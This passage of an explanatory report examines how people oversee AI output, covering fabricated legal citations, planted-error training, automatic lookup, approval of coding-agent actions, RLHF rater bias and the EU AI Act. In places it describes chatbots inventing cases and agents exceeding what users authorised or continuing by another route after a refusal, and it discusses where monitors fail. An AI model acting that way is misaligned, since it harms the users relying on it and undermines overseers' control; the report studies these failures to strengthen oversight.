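People may check more carefully if they expect to justify their work, but it matters what they have to justify. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students use a flight simulator. Students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not held accountable. Being accountable for other things, such as speed, did not help in the same way. Law firms that closely track deadlines and billable hours may therefore be holding their lawyers accountable for the wrong things.

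*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result from a smaller experiment, in which 52 students used an automated aid to identify targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

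The results were less encouraging for professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. But this was a correlation found afterwards, and conscientious pilots might both feel more accountable and check more.

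Lawyers are more like these pilots than like students because they already answer for their work. More accountability may change little for someone who already risks a licence. In a 1999 review of the research, Lerner and Tetlock concluded that accountability encourages careful thought mainly when people learn about it before they commit themselves. People who have already committed tend to defend what they did. A judge's order to explain a bad brief comes after the lawyer has filed it, and several of the lawyers who received such an order answered with excuses.

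### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An overseer who forms a judgment before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two, and a disagreement gives them a reason to look more closely. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictured meals. Some made their own choice before they saw a simulated AI's suggestion. Others had to wait for the suggestion or click to request it. Taken together, these designs led people to follow wrong suggestions less often than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared straight away.

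The designs did not eliminate the problem, and people gave the worst ratings to the ones that helped most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't. This makes them less useful for preventing repeated errors, because an overseer who has already skipped a check may well be in the second group.

Later tests of having people judge for themselves before seeing an AI's advice found both benefits and drawbacks. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge whether defendants in fictional cases were guilty. Wrong advice from a supposed AI system misled them more when it came before their own judgment than when it came after. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rated it as less useful,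 but they did not take longer.

Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's suits diagnosis better than drafting. A doctor can assess a scan first, but a lawyer can't check whether a case exists until the chatbot mentions it. The lawyer could still write down the main argument and the leading cases beforehand, and would then notice when the chatbot relied on something unfamiliar, but would still need to look it up.

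### Planted errors

Airport screeners mostly look at X-rays of harmless luggage. To keep them alert, security agencies use software that inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the image of a real bag. Screeners learn at once that it was a test, whether they press the alarm or let the bag through. The software gives them frequent practice, immediate feedback and a record of how much they miss, all of which people overseeing AI usually lack.

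People are more likely to miss something when it rarely appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same effect in radiologists, who missed 12% of cancers in a test set in which half the cases were cancers, and 30% when the same cases were scattered through their ordinary work.

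When targets are rare, people become more willing to decide that nothing is there, and they often stop looking sooner. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) showed that some misses are hasty button presses, which people correct if they get the chance. But Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found the effect very hard to remove in more difficult searches. A short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback did work. Afterwards, people kept searching well for a while without feedback, even though targets were rare again.

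Fake citations can be about as rare as the tools were in the hardest condition. At the lowest rate Liu and colleagues measured, about one citation in 80 was fake. A legal research tool could add a few fakes to each draft, show the lawyer which ones they missed, and remove them all before filing. Close reading wouldn't reveal the fakes, so the lawyer would soon learn that the only way to catch them is to look cases up.

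No one seems to have tried this with lawyers. The nearest evidence is Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, in which programmers fixed more hidden defects after seeing which ones they had missed. Planted images don't guarantee good screening. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had got mock weapons or explosives through American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although screeners had been seeing planted images for years. Some of those failures involved searches of people rather than bags.

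The planted errors also have to resemble the real ones. Lawyers who practise only on nonexistent cases will probably get better only at finding nonexistent cases, just as the Berlin students got better only at catching the kind of failure they had met. If the software failed to remove a planted case, the firm would file the kind of error it was trying to prevent.

### Evidence of a check

Some proposals would require lawyers to file something that is hard to produce without checking. In Trattner's model, people always check when they can't finish the task otherwise, however much they trust the AI. These proposals are meant to create that situation.

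Oliver Roberts argued in the National Law Review for a "hyperlink rule" that would require lawyers to link every cited case, statute and regulation to an official source or a reputable database. A lawyer who tried to link an invented case would search for it and find nothing. Another proposal would have lawyers submit a copy of every case they cite. Shay Elbaum's narrower version covers only unpublished cases, which are often harder for a judge to find (Lawyer Ex Machina, *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?*, 2026).

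eDiscovery Today's *Will Requiring Mandatory Hyperlinks* (2026) relayed a report that Illinois would be the first to adopt the hyperlink rule, but Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases* described it as a proposal that had not been formally implemented. Roberts told Law360 that it could help prevent repeat problems when a court already doubts a party's reliability. That seems a sensible place to start, since it would put the burden on lawyers who have already filed fakes.

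Tyler Maulsby, who represented Steven Schwartz in *Mata*, doubts that the rule would work. He points out that a chatbot can make up a web address as easily as a case, and that most leading legal AI tools already supply links that lawyers don't open. The first objection isn't very serious, because software could test every link when a lawyer files the brief. The second is harder to answer, because if the AI tool inserts the links, the lawyer can comply without looking at anything, and compliance is no longer evidence of a check.

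Requiring copies of cited cases has a similar weakness, because a chatbot can fabricate the copies too. When Judge Castel ordered the lawyers in *Mata* to provide the cases they had cited, they gave him opinions that ChatGPT had written. A copy is good evidence only if it comes from a source that the chatbot can't write to.

A genuine link shows that a case exists, but not that the lawyer read it or that it contains the quoted words. Daniel Ho of Stanford worries that links to expensive databases would shut out lawyers and judges who don't subscribe to them, and Maulsby thinks the work would fall hardest on small firms.

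John Cronan, a federal judge in New York, requires more than a plain certificate but does not require links. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating AI Disclosure Rules in New York Courts* (2025), lawyers who used AI must state whether they personally reviewed the filing for accuracy and, if so, describe the review in detail. A detailed description is harder to sign absent-mindedly, and a judge can test it later and would notice if the review consisted of running the filing through a second chatbot.

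### A second responsible person

The Alabama Supreme Court now requires the lawyer Perry Hall to find a co-signer for anything he files there. Hall represented two grandchildren in a dispute over family trusts. According to McCool (2026), in *Ibach v. Stewart*, the opposing side listed the false quotations and nonexistent cases in Hall's opening brief. In a footnote to his reply, Hall apologised for misquoting two articles and wrote, "The mistake will not recur." Later in the same footnote he cited two cases that do not exist, and the rest of the reply contained many more. Another justice, Greg Cook, found it hard to imagine how this could have happened unless Hall had used AI to write the apology.

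In April 2026 the court dismissed the appeal, ordered Hall to pay $17,200 to the other side and referred him to the state bar. It also barred him from filing anything else in that court unless another lawyer in good standing signs it. The order sets no end date. Cook agreed to the order but would have included an end date or a condition for lifting the requirement. A third justice, Brady Mendheim, had some concern about the missing limits and thought bar disciplinary proceedings would be a better place for the matter.

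A co-signer also risks losing their licence, which should encourage checking, but a co-signature doesn't guarantee a second check. LoDuca signed Schwartz's work in *Mata* after reading it only for style. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the supervising lawyers and their subordinates each said they had relied on the other, according to a summary of the Northern District of Alabama decision. A co-signer also adds very little without time to open the cases. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a local lawyer in Delaware received a faulty brief at the last minute.

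Skitka's experiment directly tested whether a second person helps. Forty-eight participants worked alone and 48 pairs worked together, with both members responsible for monitoring. The experiment detected no difference between the pairs and the people working alone in how many unannounced events they missed or how many wrong instructions they followed. On average, participants missed 31% of the events that the monitor failed to announce. If two people's lapses were unrelated, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, but the pairs' miss rate was much higher than that.

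One explanation is that the second person also had arithmetic problems to solve. Another is that people make less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites a study in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as individuals when trying to spot brief flashes. Both members of a pair also saw instructions from the same monitor, so the same instructions could mislead them both.

Opposing lawyers have a better reason to check, because they gain from finding mistakes. They were the first to flag the errors in most of the cases described earlier, and Mendheim called them "the first gatekeeper". Some courts now treat checking the other side's citations as a duty. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* describes how a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations in *Noland v. Land of the Free*. The court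 also refused to award legal fees to the opposing side, because it had not noticed the fabrications. A Minnesota judge wrote that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense".

In another California case, about custody of a dog, a lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The opposing lawyer didn't notice and drafted a proposed order that relied on them, which the trial judge adopted. When the opposing lawyer's client appealed because of the fake cases, the appeals court held that he had forfeited the argument because his own lawyer had failed to check them.

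Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, calls it "somewhat of a slippery slope" to punish lawyers whose own filings are accurate. In practice, an opponent can act only after the bad brief is filed, and someone without a lawyer may not know how to check it. Checking is also expensive. The $17,200 that Hall paid was an estimate of what his false citations had cost the other side.

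Opposing lawyers aren't always an independent check on errors, either. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi dispute over legal fees, both sides filed citations that AI had invented, according to the law firm Steptoe. Lawyers who ask a chatbot to summarise the other side's brief may repeat the invented citations in it instead of exposing them.

### Automatic lookup, and why a second chatbot is different

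Software can extract each citation from a brief, look up its volume and page in a database of court decisions, and compare the case name. This takes almost no effort, and nobody has to remember to do it if it runs on every draft. It is also a good example of an independent check, because a chatbot can invent a case with a plausible name and number, but a case gets into the database only if a court decided it.

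Asking a second chatbot is different, even if it comes from another company. What matters is

errors that get through = errors in the draft × share of *those* errors that the checker misses.

If a draft contains ten fake citations, a checker that misses 20% of fakes, and whose errors are unrelated to the drafter's, will let about two through. A second chatbot that judges citations by how they look may catch 80% of crude fakes in a test but still miss nearly all of these ten, because the first chatbot made them look right. The two chatbots were trained on much of the same text, so they have learned many of the same patterns for what a real citation looks like. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of tests. On a question with four options,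 unrelated random errors would agree only a third of the time.

A chatbot that searches a database is independent to the extent that its verdict comes from the records, but it can search badly, misread what it finds or answer without searching. Liu and colleagues' GPT-5 checker was unreliable even with search tools, so an overseer who uses such a chatbot should ask for the record itself rather than the chatbot's opinion of it.

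Plain lookup usually fails safely. If the database lacks an obscure but real decision, the software wrongly flags it and a person has to look for it. Occasionally, lookup can instead make a fake case seem real. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that when Castel attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his decision in *Mata*, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its full text, with links to other fake cases. Both services corrected this within days. They have also occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same volume and page.

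The more serious limit is that confirming a cited source exists is only the first check. Catching the errors in Hall's reply brief in *Ibach* requires three different checks.

| Check | Error in Hall's brief that it would find | Can software do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the volume and page and compare the name | A supposed insurance case whose volume and page belong to a custody dispute | Yes |
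| Search the opinion for the quoted words | Sentences about trustees' duties that do not appear in *Ex parte Seabol* | Mostly |
| Read the opinion | *Ex parte James*, cited for a rule about trustees who benefit themselves, which is about school funding | Not reliably |

Lawyers often stop after the first check. In *Pennantia v. Rose Cay Maritime*, the lawyers confirmed in LexisNexis that their cases were real and relevant. In a response reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reminder* (2025), they admitted that they had not compared the quotations with the opinions. EDRM's *Cite Checking to Find Hallucinated Cases Deemed Insufficient* (2026) describes a North Carolina lawyer who ran her briefs through a LexisNexis tool and fixed whatever looked "alarming". Her brief still contained fabricated quotations, and she had forgotten to file the certificate the court required.

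This limit matters more as AI tools improve. In *LNU v. Blanche*, as quoted in Spill's *Ninth Circuit on AI Hallucinations*, the Ninth Circuit wrote that the newest legal tools most often go wrong by misunderstanding rulings or by presenting a rejected argument as the court's decision. Lookup would not catch such errors, and a clean result might even reassure the lawyer about them. No one seems to have published an accuracy test of plain citation matching, but it would surely have caught most of the invented cases described in this report.

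### Suspension and removal

Suspending lawyers, as the Ninth Circuit did in *LNU v. Blanche*, stops them from repeating the error in that court without changing how they check their work, because they can't file anything there. In June 2026, six months after ordering the Mississippi lawyer to take a class, Judge Aycock removed all four lawyers from *Withers* and barred the two out-of-state lawyers from appearing in any case in her district for two years. Law360's *Lawyer Suspended; Court 'Deeply Troubled' By Conduct In Wake Of AI Questions* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Alabama barred another lawyer from practising in the district in May 2026, after finding that he had destroyed evidence of his AI use.

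These orders have limited reach. A lawyer barred in one district can usually keep filing in others unless the state bar acts, and most workplaces have no equivalent of a state bar. If a firm replaces the lawyer but keeps the same way of drafting, someone else may make the same error. Clients also lose a lawyer they chose, sometimes in the middle of a case.

Despite these drawbacks, such orders may be justified for people who lie to judges or ignore repeated warnings, since reminders and databases won't help with either problem. But suspensions are temporary, and the out-of-state lawyers in *Withers* can return to Aycock's district in 2028 without having shown that they now open the cases they cite.

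## How should AI oversight be designed if overseers may not learn?

An organisation should design its oversight to be good enough even if overseers check no better after a flagged error than they did before it. Any learning is then a welcome extra. A short calculation shows why it is risky to count on more:

errors passed = outputs × error rate × (1 − share checked × share of errors detected when checked).

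Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of which contain an error. The overseer checks 60% of the outputs and detects 80% of the errors in those, so on average 10.4 errors get through. After someone flags one of them, the overseer starts checking 90% of the outputs, which lowers the average to 5.6. If the overseer later drifts back to 60%, the average returns to 10.4.

Suppose the organisation adds an automatic check that removes 63% of the errors before the overseer sees the outputs. That leaves 7.4 errors, and an overseer who checks 60% of the outputs lets about 3.8 through. A relaxed overseer with this software lets fewer errors through than a worried one without it, and the software will work just as well a year after the incident.

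### When two checks miss the same errors

The figure of 3.8 assumes that the software's misses are independent of the person's, meaning that the person is as likely to catch an error the software missed as any other. That is often too optimistic, because an error subtle enough to get past the software may also be hard for a person to see.

In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands in Claude Code, paid testers were less likely to catch the commands that an automatic check also missed. Anthropic ran the check on the same 1,053 commands it had shown to the testers. The check blocked 937 and missed 116. The testers had rejected 137 of the 937 (15%) but only 6 of the 116 (5%). If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have rejected about 16 of the 116.

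| Arrangement in the 1,000-output example | Errors that get through |
|---|---|
| Overseer checks 60% | 10.4 |
| Overseer checks 90% after a flagged error | 5.6 |
| Automatic check, then overseer checks 60%, with unrelated misses | 3.8 |
| The same, with as much overlap as in Anthropic's test | About 6 |
| The same, if the overseer catches only what the software would have caught | 7.4 |

The automatic check is still worth having in every row. Even if the overseer felt so reassured by it that they stopped checking, 7.4 errors would get through instead of 10.4. An organisation that multiplied the two miss rates would expect 3.8 errors but might get nearly twice as many.

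### Test the overseer later

An organisation can measure whether overseers learn by tracking the share checked and the share detected from the formula. Software logs can often give the share checked, for example by recording whether a lawyer opened each cited case. The share detected is harder to measure because people can open the right record without taking it in. Measuring it requires outputs with known errors.

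Ordinary work supplies too few known errors to tell whether an overseer has improved. At a 2% error rate, a sample of 100 outputs contains only about two errors. An organisation would need roughly 65 known errors before the incident and 65 after it to have a good chance of telling an overseer who catches 48% of errors from one who catches 72%. Planting errors makes that feasible for a team, or for someone who reviews hundreds of outputs a month. It isn't realistic for a lawyer who files two briefs a month, and looking up every citation in a few later briefs would be more informative.

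An apology is evidence that someone accepts the error, and a course certificate shows attendance, but neither shows how they handle the next draft. Confidence is no better a guide, as Dissanayake and colleagues found with the programmers they studied. A judge who now orders a class could instead have a clerk look up ten citations from the lawyer's filings six months later, which would take an hour or two.

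A useful test comes after a delay and includes an error slightly different from the original. A law partner caught citing nonexistent cases might get a draft that misquotes a real case. People should know that such tests happen, though not when, because secret tests could make them resent the arrangement.

### Record which step failed

Incident reports should record how a reviewer missed an error, because people can miss errors in several ways that need different remedies. Dissanayake and colleagues traced what happened in each task that contained a hidden defect. Participants failed to fix 43 of these defects.

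| Where the check failed | Defects | A remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the required automatic check | 6 | Make a further check compulsory |
| Only a general check, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 | Specify what to test |
| Tested a relevant risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 | List the requirements nobody has tested |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 | Show expected and actual results together |
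| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 | Give help or more time |

The experiment did not test the suggested remedies. An order to check every output would have addressed six of the 43 failures, while more than half came from people who did check but had no particular fault in mind.

Organisations should use logs where they can to find out what people looked at, since people may not remember and may have reasons to misreport it. Time spent is only a rough substitute. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they caught and 5.8 on those they missed, but some of that difference must come from the time they took to fix the defects they caught. An unusually quick approval is therefore little more than a reason to look again.

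### Expect old habits to return

An organisation should plan its staffing around the checking rate from before an incident until later measurements justify a higher one. If it relies on the 90% rate it sees in the week after the incident, it will have too little protection within months. It would be reasonable to measure the rate again after one month, three months and a year, since Raja Rajan's second bad motion came about a year after his first fine.

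People also switch checks off. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, nearly half of the active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without their approval, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Each user probably had a sensible reason, such as a test program that triggered forty permission prompts a day, but the rule stays in place long after the reason has gone.

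Exemptions could therefore expire. If a programmer turns off approval to meet a deadline on Friday, the software could turn it back on the following week. In a related safeguard, Claude Code's automatic mode ignores users' rules that are broad enough to permit almost any code.

### Decide in advance what a second failure triggers

Courts have mostly improvised their response to a second failure, with results ranging from a $5,000 fine to a default judgment against the client. A workplace can do better by choosing the response before it knows who will be affected. For example, a firm could require a colleague to look up every citation in a lawyer's next twenty briefs after that lawyer's second fabricated citation within a year. The restriction ends when the lawyer passes a test. This changes the checking immediately and, unlike the co-signer order against Perry Hall, has a defined end.

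A commitment to act after a second failure has to be definite. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 35 people without software backgrounds wrote rules for an agent before supervising it through a simulated day. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never", and 114 of the 140 rules were "ask". The "never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered, but people approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that "ask" rules referred to them. A policy that management will "consider appropriate steps" after a second failure works like an "ask" rule, because it postpones the decision until a time when everyone is busy.

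A fixed count of failures would be unfair in high-volume work, though. In the 1,000-output example, even the overseer who checks 90% lets through between five and six errors, so a second failure is nearly certain. For such work, the trigger should be a miss rate on known errors. A count makes sense for fabricated citations because looking up a case is quick and almost always works, so a careful lawyer should submit hardly any.

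If the consequence is severe, the trigger shouldn't depend on people reporting themselves, because someone who expects to lose their job over a second error will be slow to mention it.

### Keep checking in line with output

Suppose the overseer has time for 600 checks a month, which covers 60% of 1,000 outputs. If the organisation triples its use of the AI system, the same 600 checks cover only 20% of 3,000 outputs. The number of errors that get through rises almost fivefold, from 10.4 to 50.4, even though the overseer is as careful as before.

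Asking the overseer to work three times as fast would nominally restore the share of outputs checked, but the overseer would surely catch a smaller share of the errors in them. It is better to add people, automate part of the check, limit the output or choose what to check. If the organisation can identify a fifth of outputs that contains half of the errors, using all 600 checks there cuts the number of missed errors from 50.4 to 36. That is still far above the original 10.4, so choosing what to check can't fully make up for growth on this scale.

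### Approving an agent's actions

One person may face hundreds of requests a day from a coding agent, so the design should first account for how many requests a reviewer can check reliably. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to 20%. When the system sent this reviewer all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent only the riskiest 64% of actions, even though it then let some dangerous actions run without review.

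Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed fatigue. About two-thirds of the actions were dangerous, far more than in ordinary use, so the percentages don't carry over. The general pattern is plausible because Anthropic's testers also rejected fewer dangerous commands late in a session. But asking less often doesn't by itself make people careful. The people who wrote their own rules were the most likely to approve requests, although they saw about 11 instead of 18. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone. The comparison is also not fully random, because the researcher assigned some later recruits only to the group that wrote rules. Still, an organisation should not assume that halving the number of requests will double the attention people give each one.

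*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common way to decide which AI actions need human approval. The system sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether it is reversible, then blocks some, allows low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. For example, it would allow reading a project file, block deleting the customer database, and require approval for emailing a customer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports a similar argument from Microsoft, that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers.

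An approval request must also include the information the person needs to judge it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 31 of the 290 reports about agents' handling of files involved requests that showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that requests should show whether the user could recover from the action.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information an approver needs may lie in an earlier step rather than in the action under review. An agent might read a confidential price list, which is fine, and an hour later ask to upload a spreadsheet to a supplier's site, which also looks fine. The approver can see the problem only if the request shows where the spreadsheet's contents came from.

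The agent's own explanation is a weak substitute, because whatever misled the agent may also shape the explanation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic check that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's commentary or the files and web pages the agent has read. Adding that material made the check worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The check is itself a Claude model, so it may still make some of the same errors as the agent, but hiding the commentary removes one source of shared error.

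In an early evaluation, this check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, asking the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorise it to overwrite the project's history.

The system could ask users what they intended, which they know better than any software does. For example, it could ask, "You asked me to tidy this change. Did you also want to replace the shared history?" A person can answer that in seconds, whereas deciding whether a long command is safe takes expertise and patience. Nobody appears to have tested whether such questions lead to fewer bad approvals.

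A refusal should also cover other ways of getting the same result. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests and then watched the agent continue by another route. If a user refuses to let an agent delete a folder, the refusal should also stop the agent from emptying it. Claude Code's automatic mode hands control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. This is a sensible way to set a trigger in advance for the agent's repeated failures.

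To address a user's repeated mistakes, the system could record approvals that the user later had to undo. After the second such approval for the same kind of action, it could require a preview of the effects or a backup before allowing that kind of action again. A warning to be more careful would depend entirely on the user remembering it.

### Rating answers for training

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters choose the better of two answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict those choices. The developers then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A rater's repeated error can therefore affect everyone who uses the language model, while a lawyer's repeated error harms the clients in the cases where it occurs.

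Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain when raters' mistakes cancel out and when they don't. The standard reward model assumes that

probability that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Suppose many raters compare a plain, correct answer with a polished one that cites an invented source. If they all look up the source but pick the wrong answer at random 30% of the time, 70% of their choices favour the correct answer. Its score is then higher by ln(70 ÷ 30), or about 0.85. The random errors narrow the gap between the scores without reversing it, and more ratings make the estimate of that gap more precise.

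Suppose instead that 60% of the raters never look up sources and always choose the polished answer with the invented source, while the other 40% always choose correctly. The polished answer now scores higher by ln(60 ÷ 40), or about 0.41. Collecting more ratings from the same people would make the estimate of this wrong score more precise but wouldn't correct it. Quality control that compares raters with one another could increase the error by discounting the people who looked up the source, because they disagree with the majority.

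Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis about raters under stress and a plan for testing it, but they present no data from raters. The arithmetic applies to any habit that many raters share. One careless rater among a hundred hardly matters, but raters often work under the same instructions and time pressure, which can give all of them the same bad habit.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses a bias toward answers that agree with the user. A reward model can learn to favour agreement even from data that cover both sides of an issue. The paper conjectures that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. If so, developers could reduce it cheaply by having someone else rate them.

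The reward model can also add its own errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated superficial features of answers and found that models trained to predict human preferences disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons. Developers therefore need to test the reward model as well as the raters.

AI can help raters, but the kind of help matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had people judge the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time and an AI fact-checker 87.7%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

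The researchers then showed raters different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. When raters saw its reasoning and verdict, they did worse than unaided raters where the AI was wrong. When they saw only its search results and selected quotations, they did better than unaided raters where the AI was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse where it was wrong. Overall accuracy with this help reached 91.3%. Like showing an approver where a spreadsheet came from, this approach gives people material to check and lets them reach the verdict.

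In a later round with the same pool of raters, unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, perhaps because of practice or because weaker raters had dropped out. The quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made raters less accurate. An organisation that tested its rating tool only once would have kept using it after it stopped helping.

The design rules apply to raters too. Developers can mix in comparisons whose right answer they know and look for repeated errors of one kind. But correcting a rater fixes only future ratings, and the old ones remain in the training data. Developers should therefore also keep a reliable record of who rated what and when, so that they can find the rater's earlier choices of the same kind, have someone else redo them and retrain the reward model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that the available datasets often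 lack such a record.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk AI systems in a way that helps overseers keep in mind that they may trust the systems' output too much or without thinking. The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate". Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it.

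These rules do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as education and asylum, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Annex III rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but the EU postponed them in an amending law, Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026 (FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). Most of the chatbots that law firms use for drafting probably won't count as high-risk, so Article 14 would probably not have covered the lawyers in the American cases even if they had worked in Europe.

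Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, identify several gaps. The Act's article on human oversight requires awareness of automation bias but doesn't directly require overseers to show less of it. A provider might comply, or think it has, by putting a notice in the manual. The provider also controls only part of the problem, because the organisation using the system (the "deployer") decides how many cases each overseer handles and how quickly. A separate article requires deployers to choose competent, trained overseers, but it doesn't mention automation bias.

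Enforcement will be difficult too, because it is usually impossible to tell from a single bad decision that an overseer was relying too heavily on the system. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest experimentally testing each oversight arrangement might be the "gold standard", but they doubt regulators will want to require such costly tests for every high-risk system. They also warn that pressure to avoid automation bias could make overseers reject good output.

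Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system, but it does not specify what should happen after an overseer misses an error. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this requirement makes effectiveness the legal standard. On that reading, a regulator could ask a provider or deployer for the results of later tests. This seems much more useful than asking whether the overseer has read about automation bias, since Rajan was well aware that chatbots invent cases.

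For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage to a database, the article also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border and asylum work. Separate verification is better than a shared review, in which each person can leave the work to the other. However, both people may still make the same mistake if they are looking at the same misleading pair of photographs.

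### Objections

People do learn when feedback is fast and specific. The Berlin students learned from a spacecraft that visibly kept malfunctioning, and the programmers fixed many more hidden defects after they saw their own results. Organisations should provide such feedback where they can, and later tests will show the improvement and justify lighter checks. But a lawyer may not hear about a fake case until weeks after filing it, and a rater may never hear about a bad choice. Feedback also doesn't work for everyone. About half of the programmers who missed the first hidden defect missed the second, even after seeing the result.

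Compulsory checks also take time. If each check takes five minutes, going from checking 60% to 90% of 1,000 outputs takes 25 more hours and catches 4.8 more errors, or roughly five hours per error. Most people would spend that long to catch a wrong drug dose, but not a typing mistake in an internal email. Compulsory checks can also become routine, as may have happened with the surgical checklists in Ontario. Both problems are reasons to require few checks, automate the dull ones and drop any that fail to catch planted errors. They aren't good reasons to rely on the overseer's resolve instead, because errors get through when it fails.

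The objection about skill and responsibility is harder to answer. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said, "my coding skills are getting rusty because I generate everything from AI." If software also does the checking, junior programmers will get even less practice at finding hidden defects. People may also feel less responsible for decisions a procedure makes for them.

Part of the answer is to automate only the tasks that take no judgment. A lawyer loses little by letting software confirm that a case exists, and gains time to read it. The lawyer should still decide whether the case supports the argument. Junior staff could do some of their work without AI, and planted errors would give them practice at catching mistakes. These measures reduce output, which an organisation that adopted AI to save money may not accept.

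Leaving people free to approve whatever they like doesn't guarantee much responsibility. Another of the programmers accepted code after running the tests, having understood the expected output "but not all of the implementation". That programmer had full discretion but didn't understand the code well enough to use it properly. Organisations could instead give overseers more discretion as they show that they catch errors, so that those who do well on the later tests decide for themselves what needs a closer look.
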